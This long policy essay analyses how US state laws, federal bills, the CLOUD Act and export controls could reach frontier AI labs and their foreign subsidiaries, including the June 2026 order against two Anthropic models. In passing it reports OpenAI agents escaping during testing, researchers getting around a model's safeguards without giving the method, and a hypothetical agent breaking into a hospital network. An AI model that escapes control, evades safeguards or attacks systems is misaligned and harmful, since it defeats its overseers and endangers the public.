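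The rule would apply only in part to a lab that reincorporated abroad. A lab that reincorporated in Ireland would no longer be an entity organised under American law. The rule would still cover its offices and staff in San Francisco, as persons in the United States, and any American citizens it sent to Dublin.

### What the state laws and federal bills would cover

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The definition of a developer does not depend on location, so on its wording the law covers a Chinese lab above the threshold just as it covers OpenAI. But California courts have their own presumption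 against applying state statutes to events elsewhere, which the state's Supreme Court restated in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), so a foreign lab would have a good defence for work that had no connection to California.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses similar size thresholds but explicitly covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It therefore applies to a French model that New Yorkers can use, but not to a model that a San Francisco lab uses only internally, unless staff or computers in New York are involved. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes Illinois as the third state to enact such a law.

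Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties depend on the size of the whole corporate group over three years. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

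A foreign lab with American customers fits this definition. It is much less certain that the bill covers an American lab's foreign subsidiary, because it does not expressly state that it applies abroad. Its broadest phrase, "foreign commerce", is the kind of general reference that the Supreme Court found insufficient in *Morrison*. Government lawyers could point to the form that large developers must use to register, which has separate entries for the principal place of business and for each office in the United States. The drafters evidently expected some developers to be based abroad. That helps to show that the bill covers foreign companies, but it is weak evidence that the bill covers work done abroad.

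The definition of "affiliate" adds to the doubt. The FRONTIER Act counts companies that control one another "through an intermediary", while SB 53 counts direct control as well. Read literally, the federal definition would cover an Irish company that OpenAI owned through a Dutch one, but not an Irish company that it owned directly. This matters because the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders, which can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, bind the developer's affiliates. A judge might well read the definition more broadly, and an order also binds anyone who knows of it and helps the developer defy it. Adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would fix the problem.

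The bill is stronger on models that stay inside a company. Large developers would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, and the Secretary could suspend internal use as well as release. The bill leaves one gap because it defines a foundation model, a category that includes every frontier model, as one "made available or used" in commerce. A lab could argue that a half-trained model nobody has yet used falls outside this definition, even though the Secretary has power to suspend "development".

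Penalties run to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a new violation, and to $10 million a day for breaching an emergency order. Anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. An executive in California who told a foreign subsidiary to ignore such an order would therefore risk prison, if the order validly applied to the subsidiary.

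Compute could become a worse guide to a model's danger under the bill over time. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking into account gains in algorithm and hardware efficiency, but could only raise them. If labs learned to build equally dangerous models with 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is at an earlier stage. The November outline provides for safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The announcement of the outline uses the term "frontier labs" without defining it or mentioning work abroad. The sponsors published draft text on 2 December,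 while still seeking comments.

| Law or bill | Who counts | Highest civil penalty | Foreign developer | US lab's foreign subsidiary | Model used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | $1 million per violation | Yes on its wording, but doubtful for work with no tie to California | Doubtful if it works wholly abroad | Yes, through risk summaries sent to the state |
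| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar sizes, and the model needs a link to New York | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yes, if the model is available in New York | Only with the same link | Only if New York staff or computers are involved |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; more duties by group revenue and spending | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for breach of an emergency order | Yes, if it does business with the US | Uncertain, for want of an express statement | Yes |
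| SAFE AI Act (announcement of outline) | "Frontier labs" | Amount not given | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes measures including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He also wants a lab to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Most of these measures would take effect before a lab sold anything, so a statute based on sales could not enforce them. The waiting period would also need to cover companies the lab controls, because otherwise a lab could let an overseas subsidiary start using the new model on the first day.

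Safety advocates criticized Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now.

### State laws, their limits and the dispute over preemption

California, New York and Illinois are regulating companies whose customers are mostly elsewhere. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations, and courts infer from it some limits on what states may do alone. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers' groups challenged a California law that bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. California produces almost none of the pork it eats, so farms in other states bore the cost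 of compliance. The groups argued that a state law is invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected that rule and treated discrimination against out-of-state businesses as the main concern.

The decision helps SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which treat local and outside labs alike. A state may apparently set safety conditions for models sold within its borders even if a lab then has to change how it trains them in another state. But the Court did not approve laws that directly regulate dealings with no connection to the state, so a Californian rule for a Texan lab with no staff, computers or users in California could be struck down. California has a better claim over labs with headquarters there. In *Skiriotes v. Florida* (1941), the Supreme Court let Florida punish one of its own citizens for the way he gathered sponges outside its waters. Claims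 over foreign labs also raise the problem that states may not prevent the federal government from speaking with one voice on foreign trade.

Congress can preempt state laws, which means overriding them with federal law. Obernolte and Trahan first proposed this in June 2026, in a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft's three-year ban on state laws about AI development. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thought the draft could displace all three frontier statutes.

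Supporters want companies to face one set of rules. The sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents a clear national standard as a way to protect consumers without holding back American companies. Many in the industry and the Trump administration agreed, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The case for one standard is stronger where the rules nearly match. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's frontier provisions closely follow those of the three states, so a lab would gain little safety by complying with four versions. A national law is also better suited to work abroad, because Congress can extend a statute to foreign subsidiaries with far less constitutional doubt than California can.

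Opponents of preemption include conservatives who defend the states' powers, such as Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called it a "non-starter". Others object to the timing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that the June draft relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist, so overriding state law first would leave a period with no working rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

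The July bill was narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the bill's targets. General laws would still apply, so California could still have brought its unfair competition and nuisance suit against OpenAI.

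Even the narrower clause protected every company that builds or owns an AI model, while the federal duties fell only on developers above 10²⁶ operations, so neither a state nor the federal government could have required a smaller developer to report a catastrophic accident. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that nothing tied the preemption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency rules, the ban on state rules could remain in force.

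The sponsors' position then shifted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in December that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not preempt stronger state laws. Neither would the SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors call "a floor – not a ceiling", nor Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require a licence before release. The dispute continues, since a Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) combined a federal power to block models with an override of state AI laws. A federal minimum seems better while the federal system is untested. Labs would have to follow more than one set of rules, but state laws would still apply if the federal agency were weak or delayed.

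### A scope clause and five hard cases

Suppose that Congress adopted the following clause, with "frontier model" defined elsewhere in the statute:

> 1. This Act applies to conduct inside and outside the United States.
> 2. A company is covered if it and its affiliates together spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the past three years, and it (a) is organised under American law, (b) has its principal place of business in the United States, (c) trains a frontier model in the United States, or (d) offers a frontier model to people in the United States. Its affiliates are all the companies that directly or indirectly control it, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it.
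> 3. A company that meets (a) or (b) owes the duties in this Act for every frontier model that it, or any company it controls, trains, stores or uses anywhere. A company that meets only (c) or (d) owes them for the models it trains or offers in the United States.
> 4. One company controls another if it holds more than half of the other's votes or can in practice direct its management.
> 5. If a company meets (a) or (b) when it, or a company it controls, begins to train a model, the company owes the duties for that model until it has deleted every copy of the weights, wherever it later moves.

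Suppose a San Francisco lab owns an Irish company that has no American customers and trains a model on rented computers in Norway. Paragraph 1 overcomes the presumption that a statute doesn't apply abroad, and paragraph 3 places the duties on the parent. If the Irish company skips a required test, the government can fine the parent in California without proving that the American executives ordered the omission. An "all reasonable steps" standard might require that proof.

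**The parent reincorporates after training begins.** Two months into a six-month training run, the lab's shareholders vote to turn the lab into an Irish company. The staff stay in San Francisco. The company no longer meets (a), but it still meets (b) because its officers direct the business from California, so its duties continue in full. If the officers move to Dublin as well, paragraph 5 preserves the duties for the model already in training. It does not cover a new model that the company starts in Ireland, unless the company uses American computers or offers the model to Americans. Ireland could object that the United States was regulating an Irish company. The United States would reply that the company took on the duty while it was American. That argument is reasonable, but no court has tested it for AI.

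**Nobody outside the company uses the model.** Researchers at Google DeepMind in London use an unreleased model to write code for its successor. Alphabet is a Delaware company and controls the British subsidiary, so it is responsible for meeting the rule's duties for that use. Paragraph 3 covers storing and using a model, so the duties apply even without a sale. A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes would depend on this wording. Britain could also regulate the work on its own territory, and a lab might then receive conflicting orders.

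**The lab owns exactly half of a joint venture.** An American lab and a foreign state fund each hold 50 per cent of a company in Abu Dhabi that trains a frontier model. A test of more than half the votes, like the one in the outbound investment rule, does not cover this company. The practical test in the second part of paragraph 4 might cover it if the American lab chose the managers and supplied the training methods, but the lab would contest each of those facts. If Congress lowered the threshold to "half or more", the next venture would avoid it by giving the American partner 49 per cent. The rule therefore needs the practical test, even though it is likely to cause litigation.

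**A foreign lab publishes its weights.** If DeepSeek put a new model on a public website and Americans downloaded it, a court could treat this as an offer to people in the United States. DeepSeek would then be a covered company for that model if its spending passed $1 billion, which the government would have to prove without published accounts. Even with that proof, a fine would probably go unpaid, because DeepSeek has no known American office or computers. The government could enforce the rule against American cloud companies that run copies of the model for customers. Paragraph 3 would place the duties on those that spend more than $1 billion on AI research, such as Amazon and Google, because they store the model. Smaller cloud companies fall below the spending line, so Congress would have to regulate them separately if it wanted the duties to cover every hosted copy.

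## Getting evidence that is stored abroad

A safety statute can cover a lab's Irish subsidiary and still be hard to enforce if the proof of a violation is on a server in Dublin. American officials have no right to search that server without Ireland's consent. They can order the parent company in California to produce the records, but the parent may reply that it does not control them or that European law forbids sending them.

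### The Microsoft warrant and the CLOUD Act

In 2013 federal investigators served a warrant on Microsoft's headquarters in Washington state for an email account they believed drug traffickers were using (Howe 2018, *Justices officially declare Microsoft email case moot*). Microsoft found that the emails were on servers in Dublin and asked a court to cancel that part of the warrant, although its US staff could have retrieved the emails from their desks. According to Midpage's *United States v. Microsoft Corp*, a magistrate judge and a district judge both refused, and the district judge found the company in contempt.

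A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. The warrant rested on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which did not mention data abroad, so the court looked for the statute's "focus", as *Morrison* required. It decided that the focus was users' privacy and that the invasion of privacy would take place in Ireland. The government had argued that the relevant conduct was Microsoft's disclosure, which would take place in the United States.

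Congress ended the dispute in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule, by passing the CLOUD Act. The act requires providers to preserve and disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control" whether the data are stored inside or outside the country (U.S. Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*). The government obtained a new warrant under the amended law, and in April the U.S. Supreme Court (2018) declared the case moot.

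### What a request requires

The Act covers electronic communication services, which let users send or receive messages, and remote computing services, which offer the public computer storage or processing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) lists email, phone, social media and cloud storage companies as examples, and excludes companies that merely have some interaction with the internet, such as certain online shops.

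The Stored Communications Act probably covers AI labs. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, notes that courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications for two decades, and argues that prompts and a model's answers are no different. Investigators seem to agree. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a child exploitation case in which a warrant served on OpenAI identified an unknown suspect by what he had typed into ChatGPT. The warrant application cited the Act, though Pfefferkorn allows that the agent may have copied a template.

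Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, investigators need stronger legal process for more private data:

- For the contents of messages, they need a warrant, which a judge grants on probable cause to believe that the data contain evidence of a specific crime. The statute still allows a subpoena for some contents, but since an appeals court ruling in 2010 the large providers have generally insisted on a warrant.
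- For other account records, they need at least a court order, based on specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation.
- For names, addresses, session times and payment details, a subpoena is enough.
- To stop a provider deleting any of this, they need only ask. The provider must keep the records for 90 days, and for another 90 if officials renew the request.

Such requests are becoming routine. OpenAI received 75 requests for contents in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in 62 cases. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 such requests for the first half of 2026. Anthropic received two in the second half of 2025.

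The Act does not define "possession, custody, or control", and *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) blames this gap for some of the confusion in Europe about the law. The Justice Department calls a parent's control over a subsidiary's data a "fact-dependent inquiry". Judges would probably borrow from civil lawsuits, where some courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the documents and others ask whether it has the practical ability to get them. The appeals court that covers California uses the legal-right test. In 1999 it refused to make the American firm in the Coopers & Lybrand accounting network produce the Swiss firm's papers, because the American firm had no power to compel the Swiss one. A lab that wholly owns its Irish subsidiary would find it harder to refuse, since it can replace the subsidiary's directors.

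The Act does not depend on where a provider is incorporated. The Justice Department holds that it covers any provider with enough American contacts for a court to have jurisdiction, so a lab that became an Irish company but stayed in San Francisco would still have to comply. If the headquarters and the records moved too, officials would have a harder case, because an American sales subsidiary usually cannot compel its foreign parent to hand over records.

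### Objections and agreements with other governments

A provider that receives a demand for contents has 14 days to ask the court to quash it. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. The judge then weighs both governments' interests, the penalties the provider faces abroad, the importance of the evidence and whether investigators could get it in a less damaging way. Until the judge rules, the provider normally has to preserve the data but does not have to hand them over.

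A foreign government qualifies only if it has a CLOUD Act agreement in force and gives providers a similar chance to object. Ireland has no such agreement. A provider with data there can still ask a court to consider comity, the practice of weighing another country's laws and interests, but it has no statutory right to a hearing on that basis.

Under an agreement, investigators in one country can send orders directly to providers in the other, and each government removes its legal barriers to compliance. Without one, investigators often have to make a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, which can take many months. Agreements cover only serious crime. The Justice Department rules out their use for civil or administrative inquiries, so Britain's agreement would not help a British safety regulator get logs from Anthropic.

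Daskal (2026), in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*, counts only two agreements in eight years. The dates below come from her account, Lawfare and the U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources*.

| Government | Status | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | In force | Signed October 2019, effective 2022 |
| Australia | In force | Signed December 2021, effective 2024 |
| Canada | Talks stalled | Announced in 2022 |
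| European Union | Talks stalled | Began in 2019, resumed in March 2023 |

The politics have become less favourable to new CLOUD Act agreements. Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026) urges Canada to suspend its talks, citing Microsoft's admission to the French Senate in 2025 that it could not guarantee to keep data from American authorities. The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio ordered American diplomats to defend the Act, and named a French security certificate and a proposed EU cloud law as measures that shut out American companies. EU governments aim to adopt the cloud law in late 2027, according to EconoTimes (2026).

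### What the Act could give a safety regulator

The Act is useful when a customer misuses a model. If someone in Germany asked a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, American prosecutors could seek the prompts, answers and uploaded files from the lab, wherever it stored them.

Most of the evidence that a safety regulator needs, such as training records, internal evaluations, engineers' messages and model weights, belongs to the lab rather than to a customer. When OpenAI's agents escaped during testing in the summer of 2026, the logs recorded the company's own experiment, and the Act would probably not cover such logs if the lab held them. It could cover them if a cloud company did. A lab that rents servers from Amazon is Amazon's customer, so the evaluation reports or even weights that it keeps there are a customer's stored files. This route is of limited use because the Justice Department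 tells prosecutors to go to the business itself where practical, and the Act does not require a provider to decrypt anything.

A civil regulator could use little of this directly. Like any government agency, it could ask a provider to preserve records, and if Congress gave it subpoena power, it could obtain names, session times and payment details. To get the rest, it would have to persuade prosecutors to open a criminal case. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act carry civil penalties, so a skipped safety test would not by itself justify a warrant. A break-in at another company might justify one if prosecutors had reason to think someone intended it.

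### Subpoenas and civil discovery

For a lab's own records, an ordinary subpoena works better, and American courts have enforced subpoenas for documents abroad for decades. In the early 1980s, grand juries in Florida subpoenaed the Miami office of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for records held at its Caribbean branches. The bank objected that secrecy laws there made disclosure a crime, but an appeals court upheld contempt findings against it in 1982 and 1984. The fine in the second case was $25,000 a day and totaled $1.825 million.

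The bank was foreign, but its presence in Miami was enough, so this power would also still apply if a lab reincorporated abroad. But a subsidiary, unlike a branch, is a separate company, so a lab could still dispute that it controls the subsidiary's files. These subpoenas are also used in criminal investigations, and grand jury secrecy would normally stop prosecutors from passing the documents to a civil regulator.

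A regulator's subpoenas reach only as far as its statute allows. In *CFTC v. Nahas* (1984), an appeals court refused to enforce a subpoena that the commodities regulator had served on a Brazilian in Brazil, because Congress had not authorised service abroad. Congress later authorised it. A safety regulator could avoid the problem by serving the American parent company, if the regulator's statute covered records held by subsidiaries.

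Once a government has sued, it can use civil discovery, in which each side must show the other its evidence. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), people injured in a plane crash in Iowa sought documents from the aircraft's French makers. The makers argued that the plaintiffs had to use a treaty on taking evidence abroad and that a French blocking statute forbade the makers to answer. The Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional and that the French law did not remove an American court's power to order disclosure. It told judges to consider how important and specific the request is, where the information originated, whether there is another way to get it, and each country's interests.

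California can use discovery in its suit against OpenAI, but a defendant normally has 30 days to answer a request for documents, and disputes take longer. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains that the Stored Communications Act also generally forbids providers to disclose customers' chats to private litigants. Even so, a court in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT queries despite its deletion policy (Lubbe and Epstein, 2025). That duty ended within months, but the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

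### The conflict with Article 48 of the GDPR

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts the export of personal data (information about identifiable people). Under Article 48, a foreign court's judgment or a foreign agency's order to hand over such data has force in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article leaves open other grounds for transfer, and much of the legal argument is about how broad those grounds are.

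The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, said in guidelines adopted in 2025 that a company receiving a foreign order without such an agreement needs a lawful reason to process the data and a separate ground for exporting them. The company might argue that the transfer is necessary for a legal claim, or for an important public interest that European law recognises, but the Board reads these exceptions narrowly. Fines for unlawful transfers can reach 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 over its routine transfers of Facebook users' data to the United States.

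American judges usually order disclosure anyway and limit who may see the data. In *Finjan v. Zscaler* (2019), a patent case in California, the court made a security company produce a British employee's emails, noting that a confidentiality order already protected them. Companies often negotiate a narrower request, replace names with codes or send only copies they already hold in the United States. Courts sometimes defer to the foreign law. In *Volkswagen v. Valdez* (1995), the Texas Supreme Court refused to make Volkswagen hand over its internal German phone book because German privacy law forbade it and the plaintiffs could get much of the information elsewhere.

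The conflict is narrower for safety evidence, because evaluation scores contain no personal data, and neither do most records of a training run once someone has removed the engineers' names. Since September 2025, however, the EU's Data Act has applied a similar rule to non-personal data that cloud companies hold in Europe, which gives a regulator another reason to ask the lab for the evidence rather than its cloud provider.

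### Requiring labs to keep records at home

Congress could avoid many of these disputes by requiring labs to keep the evidence in the United States. A safety statute could make the parent hold copies of test results, training records and incident logs for every company it controls, and produce them within a fixed number of days. The parent could no longer argue that the records are outside its control, because not having them would be a violation.

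The copies would still have to leave Europe lawfully. Companies that have joined the 2023 EU-US Data Privacy Framework can send personal data to the United States under it. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the framework's two predecessors and could strike this one down too, so the statute should let labs replace customers' names with codes before copying. The statute would also have to state that the duty applies despite the Stored Communications Act, or labs could withhold customers' prompts. The copying rule should exclude model weights, because each extra copy gives thieves another target and inspectors can examine the weights where they are stored.

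Inspections face legal limits both in the United States and abroad. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police search hotel registers on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to seek independent review before facing a penalty. A lab would need a similar chance, which a judge could provide within days. Inspections outside the United States need the host government's consent even if the company agrees. For years China denied American inspectors access to the files of firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. It granted access in 2022, after Congress threatened to end trading in those companies' shares. Evaluators working inside the labs, as Amodei proposes, would need to make fewer formal demands because they would already have seen much of the evidence.

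The statute's scope clause determines whether such a duty continues to apply after a lab moves, but US authorities could still reach copies already in the United States wherever the lab went.

### Two weeks to get logs from Dublin

Suppose a Delaware company based in San Francisco serves its European customers through a wholly owned Irish subsidiary. This arrangement is common. OpenAI serves European users through an Irish company (OpenAI, 2025), and ConductAtlas reproduces a clause that makes Anthropic's Irish company responsible for European users' personal data. Now suppose an AI agent working for a German customer on servers in Dublin breaks into a hospital network in Ohio. The Irish subsidiary holds the logs, and an American regulator wants them within two weeks because the same model is running in American hospitals.

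If the statute does not require labs to keep copies of their records in their home country, the regulator should ask the parent in writing on the first day to preserve everything, and serve it with a subpoena for the agent's actions, the model version and the safeguards in use. Serving the Irish company would achieve little, since the regulator cannot compel anyone in Dublin. If engineers in San Francisco can open the logs, the parent will struggle to deny that it controls them. A cooperative lab could remove customers' details and send the technical records within the two weeks.

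The German customer's prompts would take longer to get. The regulator would have to ask prosecutors to seek a warrant, and the prosecutors could probably show that a crime had taken place. The lab could not use the 14-day procedure, because Ireland has no agreement, but it could refuse, citing Article 48, and ask the court to weigh Irish interests. Microsoft's dispute lasted more than four years. If lives were at risk, American law would let the lab disclose the prompts voluntarily, and Anthropic's policy includes an exception for such emergencies. But the lab would not have to disclose them, and it would still need a legal ground under European law to do so. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in one case.

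An uncooperative lab could miss the deadline even for the technical records, since the regulator would need a court order to enforce its subpoena. California was still complaining about redacted messages more than six weeks after it subpoenaed OpenAI, even though no foreign law blocked disclosure. The European Commission, which can demand information under the AI Act, might get the logs sooner, but it would have no duty to share them.

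Under a record-keeping duty, the parent would already have a coded copy of the logs in California. The regulator could demand it on the first day, and a refusal would start daily fines. The lab could still ask a judge to review the demand, but it could not object that the logs were in Ireland. The regulator would need Irish help only for what the copy left out, such as the customer's name.

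## Ordering a home lab to withdraw a model: the June 2026 case

Even with evidence, a regulator needs the power to stop a model, and Congress has not passed a law that lets officials order a frontier lab to withdraw one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls instead, and two of Anthropic's models went offline worldwide within hours.

### Exports, licences and "is informed" letters

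The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR apply to items in the United States and to American-origin items wherever they are.

In the simplest case, an export means sending something out of the United States. A re-export sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within the same foreign country. The item can be information as well as a physical object. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use something else, so a company that emails the design of a controlled chip to Seoul has exported that design.

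A company makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A firm in Austin that shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa has exported them to India under this rule. American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

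Most American products can be exported to most destinations without a licence. Whether one is needed depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS publishes the general requirements, but it can also privately send a single company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for certain exports as soon as it arrives. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it published a wider rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but need not approve a letter (S&P Global, 2026).

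### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations that defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computers to it, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to help find flaws in software. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much this mattered. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the weakness in the safeguards grave, and said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or pull the model and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic thought the weakness was narrow and the model's help routine. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)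 that several weaker models already on the market could find the same software flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Accounts of the hours before the order are hard to reconcile. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) describes several calls in which Amodei argued to senior officials that the flaw was limited. It also quotes a source close to Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier word of a national security threat. Anthropic may have known that officials were worried about the safeguards without knowing that they were considering export controls, but this is unclear from the public record.

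Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models (Reuters in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). He gave no details of the flaw.

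The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic shut them down for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed online. The order also covered the company's foreign employees, including those working in San Francisco.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, objected that nobody can yet make a model's safeguards perfect, so if a narrow flaw justified a recall, almost any frontier model could be recalled. The company did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted that power to come from a statute, with a transparent process and decisions based on technical facts.

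### How the government lifted it

On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what standard he had applied, what evidence he had, and whether other models with similar abilities would face the same treatment. One of them was Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. The members also asked when officials had first raised their concerns and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

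Meanwhile, Anthropic and the government were negotiating. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, and that Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, and to let foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic use it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) quotes Lutnick as keeping the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline.

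Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks programmers' harmless requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards and called them extraordinarily strong. Its verdict on the old safeguards weakens the case for the government's worldwide ban while Anthropic fixed the flaw.

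Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments that Lutnick's letter gave as the basis for lifting the controls:

- Anthropic will look for security risks and deal with them proactively.
- It will work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models.
- It will tell the government about malicious activity.

Anthropic published a longer version the same day:

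- When a model significantly advances the frontier in areas that matter for national security, the government will get early access to the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic staff will help officials test both.
- Anthropic will notify the government quickly of serious ways around its safeguards, and share the fixes so that officials can test them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government computing power for testing.
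- It will help to write a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Commerce kept the power to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a company suing over the order, points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The letter's wording supports this. The full terms are not public, so outsiders don't know exactly what would count as a breach.

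Anthropic now has a reason to cooperate that no statute gives it. In under three weeks, it accepted commitments that resemble duties in the pending bills, including testing before release and prompt reporting. Other labs noticed, and in June OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request and released it first to government-approved partners. When asked in July whether the next lab would come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

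### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The order could be lawful only if Anthropic was exporting something, but Anthropic had not sent either model to its customers. Both models ran on servers the company controlled, and users sent requests and received text in return. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) argues that access to a capability crosses the border while the technology itself stays in the United States.

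*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote it three days after the order, before anyone had published the letter. He separates three things the government might claim to control, and the case for each is different.

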